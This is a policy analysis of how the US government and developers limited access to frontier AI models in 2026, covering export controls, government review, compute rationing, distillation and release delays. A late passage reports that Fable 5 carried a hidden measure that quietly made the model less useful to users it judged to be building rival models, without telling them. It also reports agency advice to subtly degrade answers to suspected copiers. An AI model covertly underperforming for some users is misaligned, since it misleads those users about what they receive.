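- For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work alongside them.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send its reports on threats before publishing them.
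- It will set up teams for joint research and set aside computing power for government testing.
- It will help to develop a shared voluntary standard for developers of frontier models, including a common way to rate jailbreaks.

The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic did not go back to choosing Mythos users on its own after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, when no formal control on exporting the model remained, it was still coordinating with the government over when the rest of the Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have the model again.

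### A request to OpenAI

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now treated models that capable this way.

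OpenAI's own tests had mixed results on the danger. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much output. Sol also found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level in its safety framework.

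The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but news organisations reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI objected to the arrangement and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, defenders and partners abroad. It went along because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

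CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, but a White House official promptly disputed this. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access.

The voluntary request kept OpenAI's model from the public for almost as long as the legal order had kept Anthropic's. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful, and it had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. But it made its final decision two weeks after officials had shown that they could block a competitor's model.

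### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump's order had called for. It is a joint project of the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. AI developers, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure use it to avoid scanning for the same software flaws twice and to confirm which flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which to fix first, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The White House would not name the companies involved.

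A body like this need not control anyone's access. Three days later, however, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval, and the administration was exercising this control through Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

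The report relies on only two anonymous sources, but it fits what was already public. Lutnick had attached a list of permitted organisations to his June letter, and Anthropic had publicly described coordinating with officials on the return of its other partners. The government's role seems to have become more selective by the autumn. In the instructions for its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic names the US government as a reviewer only for the top tier, Specialized Access.

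How an organisation becomes a trusted partner is much less clear. By September, membership was "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, but people outside the administration were confused about the programme. A bank that wanted early access to a new model could read Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence or OpenAI's account requirements, but it had no equivalent to consult for the government's list.

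The administration has also had trouble deciding which agencies should do this work. Trump's order gave a prominent role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps utilities, hospitals and others defend their networks. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency has no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. Its absence matters because early access is supposed to help hospitals and utilities, among others.

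### A finished framework that few people can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details when the White House called companies in for a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. People expected the framework to resemble the testing already under way. The White House then indicated that it did not plan to publish the details. Semafor's *View* partly defended this choice, arguing that a government would want to keep a head start on new cyber abilities private.

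Some of the content has leaked, including the exemption reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Most of the rest remains unknown, so any developer that was not at the briefing must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it has not seen.

The secrecy makes it hard to know how the government handled the models released in the autumn. CBS News reported on 10 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review. But companies don't have to disclose whether they take part. If a developer submits a model, changes it at the government's request and releases it a month late, the public may not learn about the review, the changes or the delay.

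The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But at the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

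In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026), a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, wrote that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters in practice for Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. If the framework rules out such sharing, an allied government could lose its chance to find problems before its citizens start using a model.

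### The September accord

In September, leading companies also signed an AI accord with the administration. Members of the White House task force met six of the signatories on 3 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed on some deadlines, CNA reported, citing a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
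| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls meant to ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These milestones cover how companies supervise their own systems, including models that no customer has seen, but not who may use a model or how long the public must wait. They fill a gap in the June order, which doesn't limit internal deployment and whose process starts when a developer chooses to approach the government. The accord is still a set of promises, and the one about the board committee is particularly weak.

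### Is this licensing?

People on both the right and the left have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary order had established involuntary preapproval, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner, makes the case at greater length. Conner argues that the government sets the standards, decides who gets a model early and influences when the public gets it, and that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. Conner also describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request, but accepts that it may have been legitimate and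 that another administration might have done something similar.

When Axios reported the government's green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official also pointed to the disclaimer in the June order.

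The two sides are partly talking about different events. The table compares the cases on features that one would expect of a licensing system.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | GPT-5.6 in June and July | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to get permission | Yes, before serving any foreign national | None | None, according to the White House |
| Penalty for going ahead | Criminal and civil | None stated | None stated |
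| Government say over early users | Lutnick's list, for Mythos 5 | Approval of about 20 customers, according to news reports | Joint selection of partners, under the order |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |

There is little dispute about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Lutnick himself called the measure a licence requirement. It lasted 18 days. GPT-5.6 is a harder case. The White House is formally right, since OpenAI would not have broken any known rule by releasing the model to everyone on 26 June.

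This answer leaves out what might have happened next. Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely models spread, and that companies now know this could happen to them if they stray from the process in the June order. That comes close to describing a mandatory system. There is also a precedent. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The compulsory order came after those requests.

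The disclaimer means that the June order did not create a licensing system, and Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But officials can get a similar result without a licensing system if developers expect a refusal to lead to export controls.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the strongest cyber models in June and July. Whether it describes the autumn is less certain, because little is public about what officials asked for and whether anyone refused. The arrangement also lacks a written standard, a deadline and a decision that developers can show to customers, all of which a licensing office would normally provide. A company could test whether the framework is voluntary by refusing a request and releasing its model anyway, but few would want to after what happened to Anthropic.

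## The case that access will stay scarce and selective

In May 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective, partly because of the US government. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Leicht thought that security worries, a shortage of computing power and Washington's own interests would each make it harder for countries and companies to buy the AI they needed, contrary to the common assumption that it would become cheap and plentiful.

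### Leicht's three pressures

When a new model could help someone hack a power company or design a biological weapon, its developer has a reason to give it first to defenders, then to trusted customers, and to everyone else only once better models exist. Anthropic had just taken the first of these steps with Mythos Preview. Leicht expected national security officials to like the arrangement and try to make it a general rule, partly out of self-interest. An intelligence agency with a stock of secret software flaws would want to know which ones a new model is about to reveal, so it could use them before anyone patches them.

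Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, gives developers a second security worry. Leicht thought that companies like China's DeepSeek, which he put 6 to 9 months behind the frontier, owed part of their success to distillation. A developer that has about six months before someone copies its model may never earn back what the model cost. Because a distiller may ask for ordinary code and essays, a developer that fears copying has to care who all its customers are, not just those who ask for dangerous things. Leicht therefore predicted stricter identity checks and tighter default limits, from developers if not from the government.

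The second pressure is the cost of serving each user. An extra copy of a program cost Microsoft almost nothing to supply, so it had good reason to sell to any country that would pay. An extra user of a frontier model, however, takes up chips that could serve someone else. Leicht concludes that foreign buyers have much less bargaining power than they had with ordinary software.

Leicht expects that once officials have a say over who gets a model, they will use it for more than safety. The Trump administration tends to bundle its demands, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade, and it could threaten to withhold model access too. The administration might also put American buyers first. Leicht cites the GAIN Act as a precedent, a proposal to give Americans first refusal on American chips.

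These pressures reinforce each other. A developer with idle chips would have good reason to take the trouble to vet a foreign customer, or to argue with officials who wanted that customer excluded, but a developer that has already sold all its capacity loses little by refusing. Distillation also draws in politicians, because it affects competition with China, and they add rules and checks that make the foreign customer even less attractive.

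### Why falling prices do not settle the matter

The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Leicht argues that efficiency gains mostly make existing abilities cheap. They might make Mythos-level ability very cheap within a year, but they would not make the successor to Mythos cheaper than Mythos. A company whose competitors or attackers have the successor will want it too.

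Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of inference compute a day for its newest model. It sets aside 100 for the government, and four customers bid for the rest. The developer reduces each offer by the cost of vetting the customer and complying with local rules. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Buyer | Units wanted | Offer per unit | Cost of checks per unit | Left for the developer | Units received |
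|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 100 | Set aside | None | None | 100 |
| American bank | 400 | $12 | $0 | $12 | 400 |
| American software company | 400 | $10 | $0 | $10 | 400 |
| American start-up | 200 | $8 | $0 | $8 | 100 |
| European hospital group | 300 | $9 | $2 | $7 | 0 |

The hospitals offer more than the start-up but get nothing, because the cost of the checks cancels out the difference. Suppose engineers then halve the computing power needed for each task. Total demand falls from 1,400 units to 700, and everyone gets what they want. Then the developer releases a better model that needs twice as much computing power per task, and all five buyers want to switch. Demand returns to 1,400 units, and the hospitals are shut out again. They can run the old model cheaply, but that may not help much if criminals are attacking them with a newer one.

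The hospitals are excluded only as long as demand for the newest model exceeds supply. If the bank moved to a rival developer, it would free 400 units, exactly enough to serve the hospitals and fill the rest of the start-up's order.

Customers seem to want the newest models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled over half of the text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

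Leicht's claim that frontier abilities keep getting more expensive is less well supported. In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at less than half the price per token of Mythos Preview. In September, it also cut by 75% the price of reusing text that Claude had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The total bill can still rise if people give newer models longer jobs, or if those models use more computing on each job. A safer claim is that the newest models remain expensive to use heavily, even as their price per token falls.

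### How developers rationed computing power

Developers were already short of computing power when Leicht wrote. In April, the Axios article *AI's compute wars* (2026) described Anthropic's paying customers hitting usage limits and outages. The shortage then affected the launches of two of the year's most important models.

The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge for it by use until it had enough capacity to put it back. The government's suspension interrupted this plan, and competition then changed it. On 20 July, although it was still short of chips, Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had left Anthropic little choice, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription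 without the company's best model.

Anthropic still rations access to Fable. According to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, free users have no access, and subscribers on the basic Pro plan normally pay by use. People on the Max and Ultra plans can put up to half of their weekly limits toward Fable, which uses up those limits faster than other Claude models.

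OpenAI had a similar problem in September with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was so high that the company stopped selling new $200-a-month subscriptions on 10 September, even though its computing capacity had grown 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says that the $200 plan is open again, that the company cancelled a planned cut to some subscribers' allowances, and that a new $500 plan includes the fastest version of Astra, which uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate.

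These companies limited usage rather than simply selling to the highest bidder, as the developer in the example did. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that they preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everybody use the model. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, shared by Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. However, the question covered plan allowances as well as true shortages, and AI companies also use allowances to sell upgrades.

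Anthropic is trying to overcome its shortage of computing power by buying more. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing power and chips through 2045, including $121.3 billion with Google and $120.5 billion with SpaceX, and it aims to double its capacity next year, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Tom Brown, who leads computing at the company, called the search for capacity "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

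Some of that capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus classed $213.8 billion of its commitments as conditional or terminable, and that SpaceX can end its supply on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic also rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI models. It warns that they could favour their own models when they allocate capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

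Capacity could also exceed demand. Anthropic owes much of this money "regardless of actual usage" (coverage of the filing, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic would still have to pay these bills if customers left. If demand slowed, Anthropic would be paying for idle chips and would have more reason to sell to the hospitals in the example.

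So Leicht was right that computing power would stay scarce, at least through November. But the shortage mostly affected how much people could use and what they paid. Anthropic and OpenAI set usage limits by subscription plan, so a person with enough money could usually pay for higher ones without belonging to a chosen group.

### Copying as a reason to watch customers

The filters on Fable 5 also covered distillation, so by June Anthropic was already trying to stop people from copying a public model, as well as from using it for help with weapons and hacking.

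In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay users' requests to get round American companies' regional bans.

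Some details look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek did the copying for two of its models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. China has rejected the accusations, but the main charge doesn't depend on the list of models, and American developers had been complaining about the same practice for months.

The agencies want developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make the data less useful. An honest customer with a large project could easily look suspicious, and might get worse answers without knowing why.

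According to Leicht, many employees of frontier labs think that usage policies and monitoring can solve distillation fairly simply. If they are right, distillation gives developers little reason to restrict who can buy access. But the agencies say that the companies they accuse spread requests across many providers and switch automatically when one blocks them, which suggests a harder problem. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that foreign developers have bought records of conversations from legitimate accounts. Checking identities would not stop this, because the person who had the conversation may be a real customer who would pass the check.

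Anthropic also told investors that it verifies customers better through some access channels than others. Congress had not yet acted by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. On this evidence, distillation has led to more filtering and more pressure to monitor customers, but not yet to the general identity checks that Leicht predicted.

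### Access as a security matter and as leverage

In its June analysis, RUSI said frontier AI was being securitised. In security studies, an issue is securitised when people come to treat it as an existential threat, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and leaving decisions to a small circle outside ordinary politics. Debate, disclosure and oversight then fall away. RUSI saw signs of this in the US and in Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

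RUSI accepted that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials and that governments can have good reasons to inspect models, but it objected to how they decide. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, under powers set out in a published law. The American order relies instead on a classified test, so a company or an allied government can't check whether officials applied it properly.

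Developers may not resist restrictions much. Without a shared standard, each one negotiates with the government alone, and RUSI points out that being close to the security agencies can bring contracts and status. Few people can see the reasons for a restriction, and those who can may benefit from it, so it could outlast the danger that prompted it.

However, securitisation describes who decides, and a small group can also decide to open access. Commerce cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June without any public process, and it lifted the controls 18 days later in much the same way.

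The evidence only partly supports Leicht's prediction that Washington would use access as a bargaining tool. In June, Commerce ended the suspension of Anthropic's models after the company promised early access and reports of misuse. This was a bargain, but about security. The law firm Mishcon de Reya links the suspension to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. If Washington was using access as pressure in that dispute, that would be closer to what Leicht feared, but the similar request to OpenAI makes this explanation less likely.

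The nearest thing to a new regional restriction on foreign governments and companies that autumn was a US rule on chip exports. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences to export advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand but excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers chips for data centres that provide a lot of remote computing to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower export-control status.

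Officials are applying economic pressure here by threatening trade penalties to protect their technology controls, whereas Leicht expected them to withhold technology to win trade concessions. The rule could still worsen the compute problem he described abroad, because a Malaysian company that wants its own chips now faces a hurdle that an American company building nearby may avoid.

China may be preparing similar tools. In October it proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the list as a collection of foreign dependencies that Beijing can exploit.

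### The order of release

Leicht expected these pressures to produce a regular sequence for each new model.

1. US national security agencies get it first. They may hold it back while they strengthen their defences or use it against adversaries.
2. The developer gives it to trusted defenders, mostly American companies with perhaps a few foreign ones. This may be quick for cybersecurity but take some weeks longer for biology.
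3. Companies that pass strict identity checks and satisfy US security concerns get nearly unrestricted access.
4. Everyone else gets it a few months after development, through chatbots and other limited products, and often without enough tokens to use it well. They get practically unlimited use only when the next generation is already in the pipeline.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar order in September, but much faster. It first opened the model to business customers with access to Daybreak. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes complaints from individual subscribers who were used to getting new models on launch day. All paying customers had the model within about a week, although OpenAI limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small set of defenders.

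The reports give different reasons for the wait. The Free Press Journal stressed Astra's hacking ability and the safety work that had already delayed the launch by several weeks, while Osmonbekov wrote that OpenAI wanted time to add computing capacity. Both could easily be true, as one would expect from Leicht's argument, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a delay is due to safety or capacity.

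The last stage has so far been more open than Leicht feared. He thought that ordinary companies might never get direct access through an API, but Anthropic sells Fable through its API at standard rates. His prediction has been more accurate for the blocked abilities. A start-up can build almost anything on Fable 5.2, but it must pass Anthropic's checks before using the model to write exploits. OpenAI has even moved its newest models to a higher Daybreak tier.

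Leicht's argument therefore gives good reason to expect delays and tiered access, and events since May mostly bear it out. It does not support a forecast of permanent closure, and Leicht did not make one. In the sequence he describes, the public eventually gets each model, because defenders patch the flaws it can find, newer models make it less worth copying, and it becomes cheaper to run. Anthropic would also struggle to pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it owes for computing power if it stopped selling its best models to the public.

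The gap between the first users and everyone else could last, since it reopens with each new model. Leicht considers the gap serious enough to propose that allied countries offer sites and energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that most countries without their own frontier models would by default get all the risks of AI and very few of the benefits. The harm from a few months' delay depends largely on whether attackers get a comparable model before a country's defenders do. Foreign hospitals and banks would be much safer if they were among the trusted defenders at the second stage, but Leicht expected most of those places to go to American companies.

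## The case that restrictions will be brief and partial

The opposite forecast to Leicht's is that developers will keep selling their best models to ordinary customers within weeks of announcing them, and that lasting restrictions will cover only a few dangerous abilities. Through November 2026, this forecast was more accurate than Leicht's about access to models. It is less comforting for anyone who needs the blocked abilities, because Anthropic and OpenAI have held some of them back for much longer than any model.

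### What a developer loses by waiting

Frontier models become outdated quickly, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. If something better replaces a model after six months, a nine-week delay means the developer loses about a third of the time in which the model sells best, and it still has to pay for its chips.

Selling to a few hundred partners can't make up for that. Anthropic's computing commitments average roughly $45 billion a year through 2045. In June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, and a million tokens of output from Mythos 5 cost $50. To cover an average year's commitments at that price, each organisation would have had to buy about 4.5 trillion tokens of output. Anthropic could charge partners more or get out of some commitments, but it would still need a mass market. Its investors need one too, because they have valued the company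 at more than $900 billion, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

A developer that waits to release a model also gives its rivals time to sell theirs. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic then cut the price to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Companies pick flattering comparisons, but a customer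 who can't buy one of these models can clearly buy another.

Even short waits annoy customers. When OpenAI released Astra to subscribers in stages, it gave paying users one reset of their usage limits for every day they waited, Notebookcheck reported.

Safeguards let a developer sell most of a model's capabilities while holding back the rest. In *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*, Jacobs reports that Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called this "the most viable" approach for Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra was a harder case for this approach, because it was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

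OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating but still released it after several weeks of work on its safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring outside the model are supposed to catch harmful requests that it doesn't refuse. The rating delayed the release and led to stronger filters, but it did not keep the model closed permanently.

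### Why governments might give way

The suspension of Fable 5 quickly raised worries about China. On 13 June, the day after the suspension began, the Chinese company Z.ai published the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and some experts rated its cyber abilities as highly as those of Mythos. Technology executives and investors complained that the controls were giving Chinese developers valuable time. In *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, Tanabe and Nitta (2026) suggest that this pressure may have helped to bring Fable 5 back. They compare the controls to American limits on exporting encryption, which became ineffective in the 1990s as equivalent products spread abroad.

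The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Wingrove and Metz reported that when the Commerce Department restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5, its spokesman talked about keeping America "the global leader in AI". But by the time officials lifted the controls, they also had a new filter and a list of promises from Anthropic, so they could have reached the same decision without considering China.

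Developers have pushed back too. OpenAI did not want the process used for GPT-5.6 to become "the long-term default". Extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", Sam Altman wrote, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story in TechCentral. OpenAI has money at stake. Altman objected to officials choosing who gets a model, and much less to officials testing it, so OpenAI's customers might still have to wait for the tests even if it got everything he asked for.

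### How long the public has waited

The table shows the time from the day a company announced a model for selected users, or withdrew one, to the day ordinary paying customers could use it.

| Case | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, until the public got Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 63 |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Reported clearance on 8 July, release on 9 July | 12 to clearance, 13 to release |
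| Fable 5.1 | No partner-only stage announced | On sale by early September | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 to 8 September | 1 to 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | No partner-only stage announced | 9 November | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No partner-only stage announced | November | 0 |

The first row combines two models. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so the 63 days are the time until the public could buy another model of the same class. GPT-6 Astra has a range because it was released in stages. It began to reach subscribers on ChatGPT's basic Plus plan on 4 September, and it became generally available to Amazon's cloud customers on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was on every platform from the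 first day.

These announced periods are shrinking, from nine weeks in the spring to two in early summer, a few days in September and none in November. Access also tends to widen before a model goes public. The Japanese government and several of the country's financial institutions got access to Mythos a week before Fable 5 came out, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded the GPT-5.6 preview globally in the two days before its public launch.

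However, the total wait may not be shrinking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra and would slow its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Customers waited 28 to 32 days from that announcement. Most of this wait is missing from the table because the delay came before OpenAI had announced any access for outsiders. A government review under the June order could add up to 30 days to this earlier period without the public knowing.

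Private testing makes the restricted periods even longer. In July the head of the design software company MagicPath wrote that he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). If he meant this literally, selected users had the model long before the preview listed in the table. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had results from Mythos 5.2 to share by the day after its launch, so it presumably had early access too. Early access for a few testers gives a much smaller advantage than an industry-wide head start, though a competitor of MagicPath might disagree.

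The size of an advance also affects how long the public waits for it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra updated models that the public already had. Mythos 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 at rediscovering known software flaws, but Mediasat notes that the two were roughly on par on Anthropic's other cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic had little reason to hold back the public version. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were bigger jumps, and the public waited 63 days for a model like Mythos Preview and about a month for GPT-6 Astra. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the next big jump will be delayed by weeks or a couple of months, even if the small updates in between are not delayed.

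Forecasters have done reasonably well on these delays. In mid-May, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that GPT-5.6 would be publicly released by 30 June at roughly 80–89%, according to Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026). It came out nine days after that date. Officials had not yet asked any developer to hold back a model when the traders made their forecast, so they had no precedent for the request that delayed GPT-5.6. On 27 June, insiders told Axios that the limits on Fable 5 could end as soon as the following week, and Commerce lifted them three days later. Both forecasts were about when a particular model would come out, which is easier to predict than how Washington will treat a model that does not exist yet.

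### What stays blocked after release

The main objection is that the public did not get everything the first users had. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to write exploits in April. In early December, Anthropic's best public model still passed such requests to a weaker one. By this measure, the restriction has lasted eight months, almost four times the 63 days in the table, and it has no planned end.

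The same thing happened at OpenAI, which kept its promise to release GPT-6 Astra within days but was late with the looser safeguards it had also promised. The public version could review code and write patches, but it refused to create even a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, promised less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak "in the coming weeks". At the end of November, 88 days later, most people with Daybreak Blue still had the standard safeguards on Astra.

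Once a developer has a filter that it trusts, most customers can use the model and the developer can collect most of the revenue. The remaining customers are security testers and biologists, who are few by comparison, and mistakes with them could be disastrous. Developers therefore have a much weaker commercial incentive to shorten the delay for these customers than for everyone else.

People whose requests are blocked also fall further behind as the restricted model improves. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Mythos 5 scored 10.75 on a June test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser; Opus 4.8, which answered Fable 5's blocked requests, scored 5.56. Anthropic has upgraded Mythos twice since then, but Help Net Security reports that blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus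 5. Customers can choose a more recent Opus model directly, but Opus 5.5 has its own filters, which blocked every attempt at a full cyber operation in Anthropic's test.

In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says the new model's protections are just as robust. Since September, Fable has also been able to look for software flaws, one of the abilities that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without going through the Cyber Verification Program, but only inside Claude Security, where the model scans their code. So fewer kinds of work are blocked, though people whose work is still blocked may be worse off relative to approved users than they were in June.

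Some limits on access have a commercial motive and little to do with weapons or hacking. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden measure that made the model less useful to anyone it detected trying to build a competing frontier AI. iTnews reports that, unlike the other filters, this one neither switched to another model nor told the user. Users could not easily measure the restriction because they would not know it had affected them.

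The forecast of brief restrictions has therefore held up better for some customers than for others. A law firm got practically all of Fable 5 on 9 June, lost it for 19 days and has had it or something better ever since. A vaccine researcher with the same subscription could find that a weaker model answered most of their important questions instead. Many more customers are like the law firm, but the debate over access is mostly about people like the researcher.

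### Three ways it could develop

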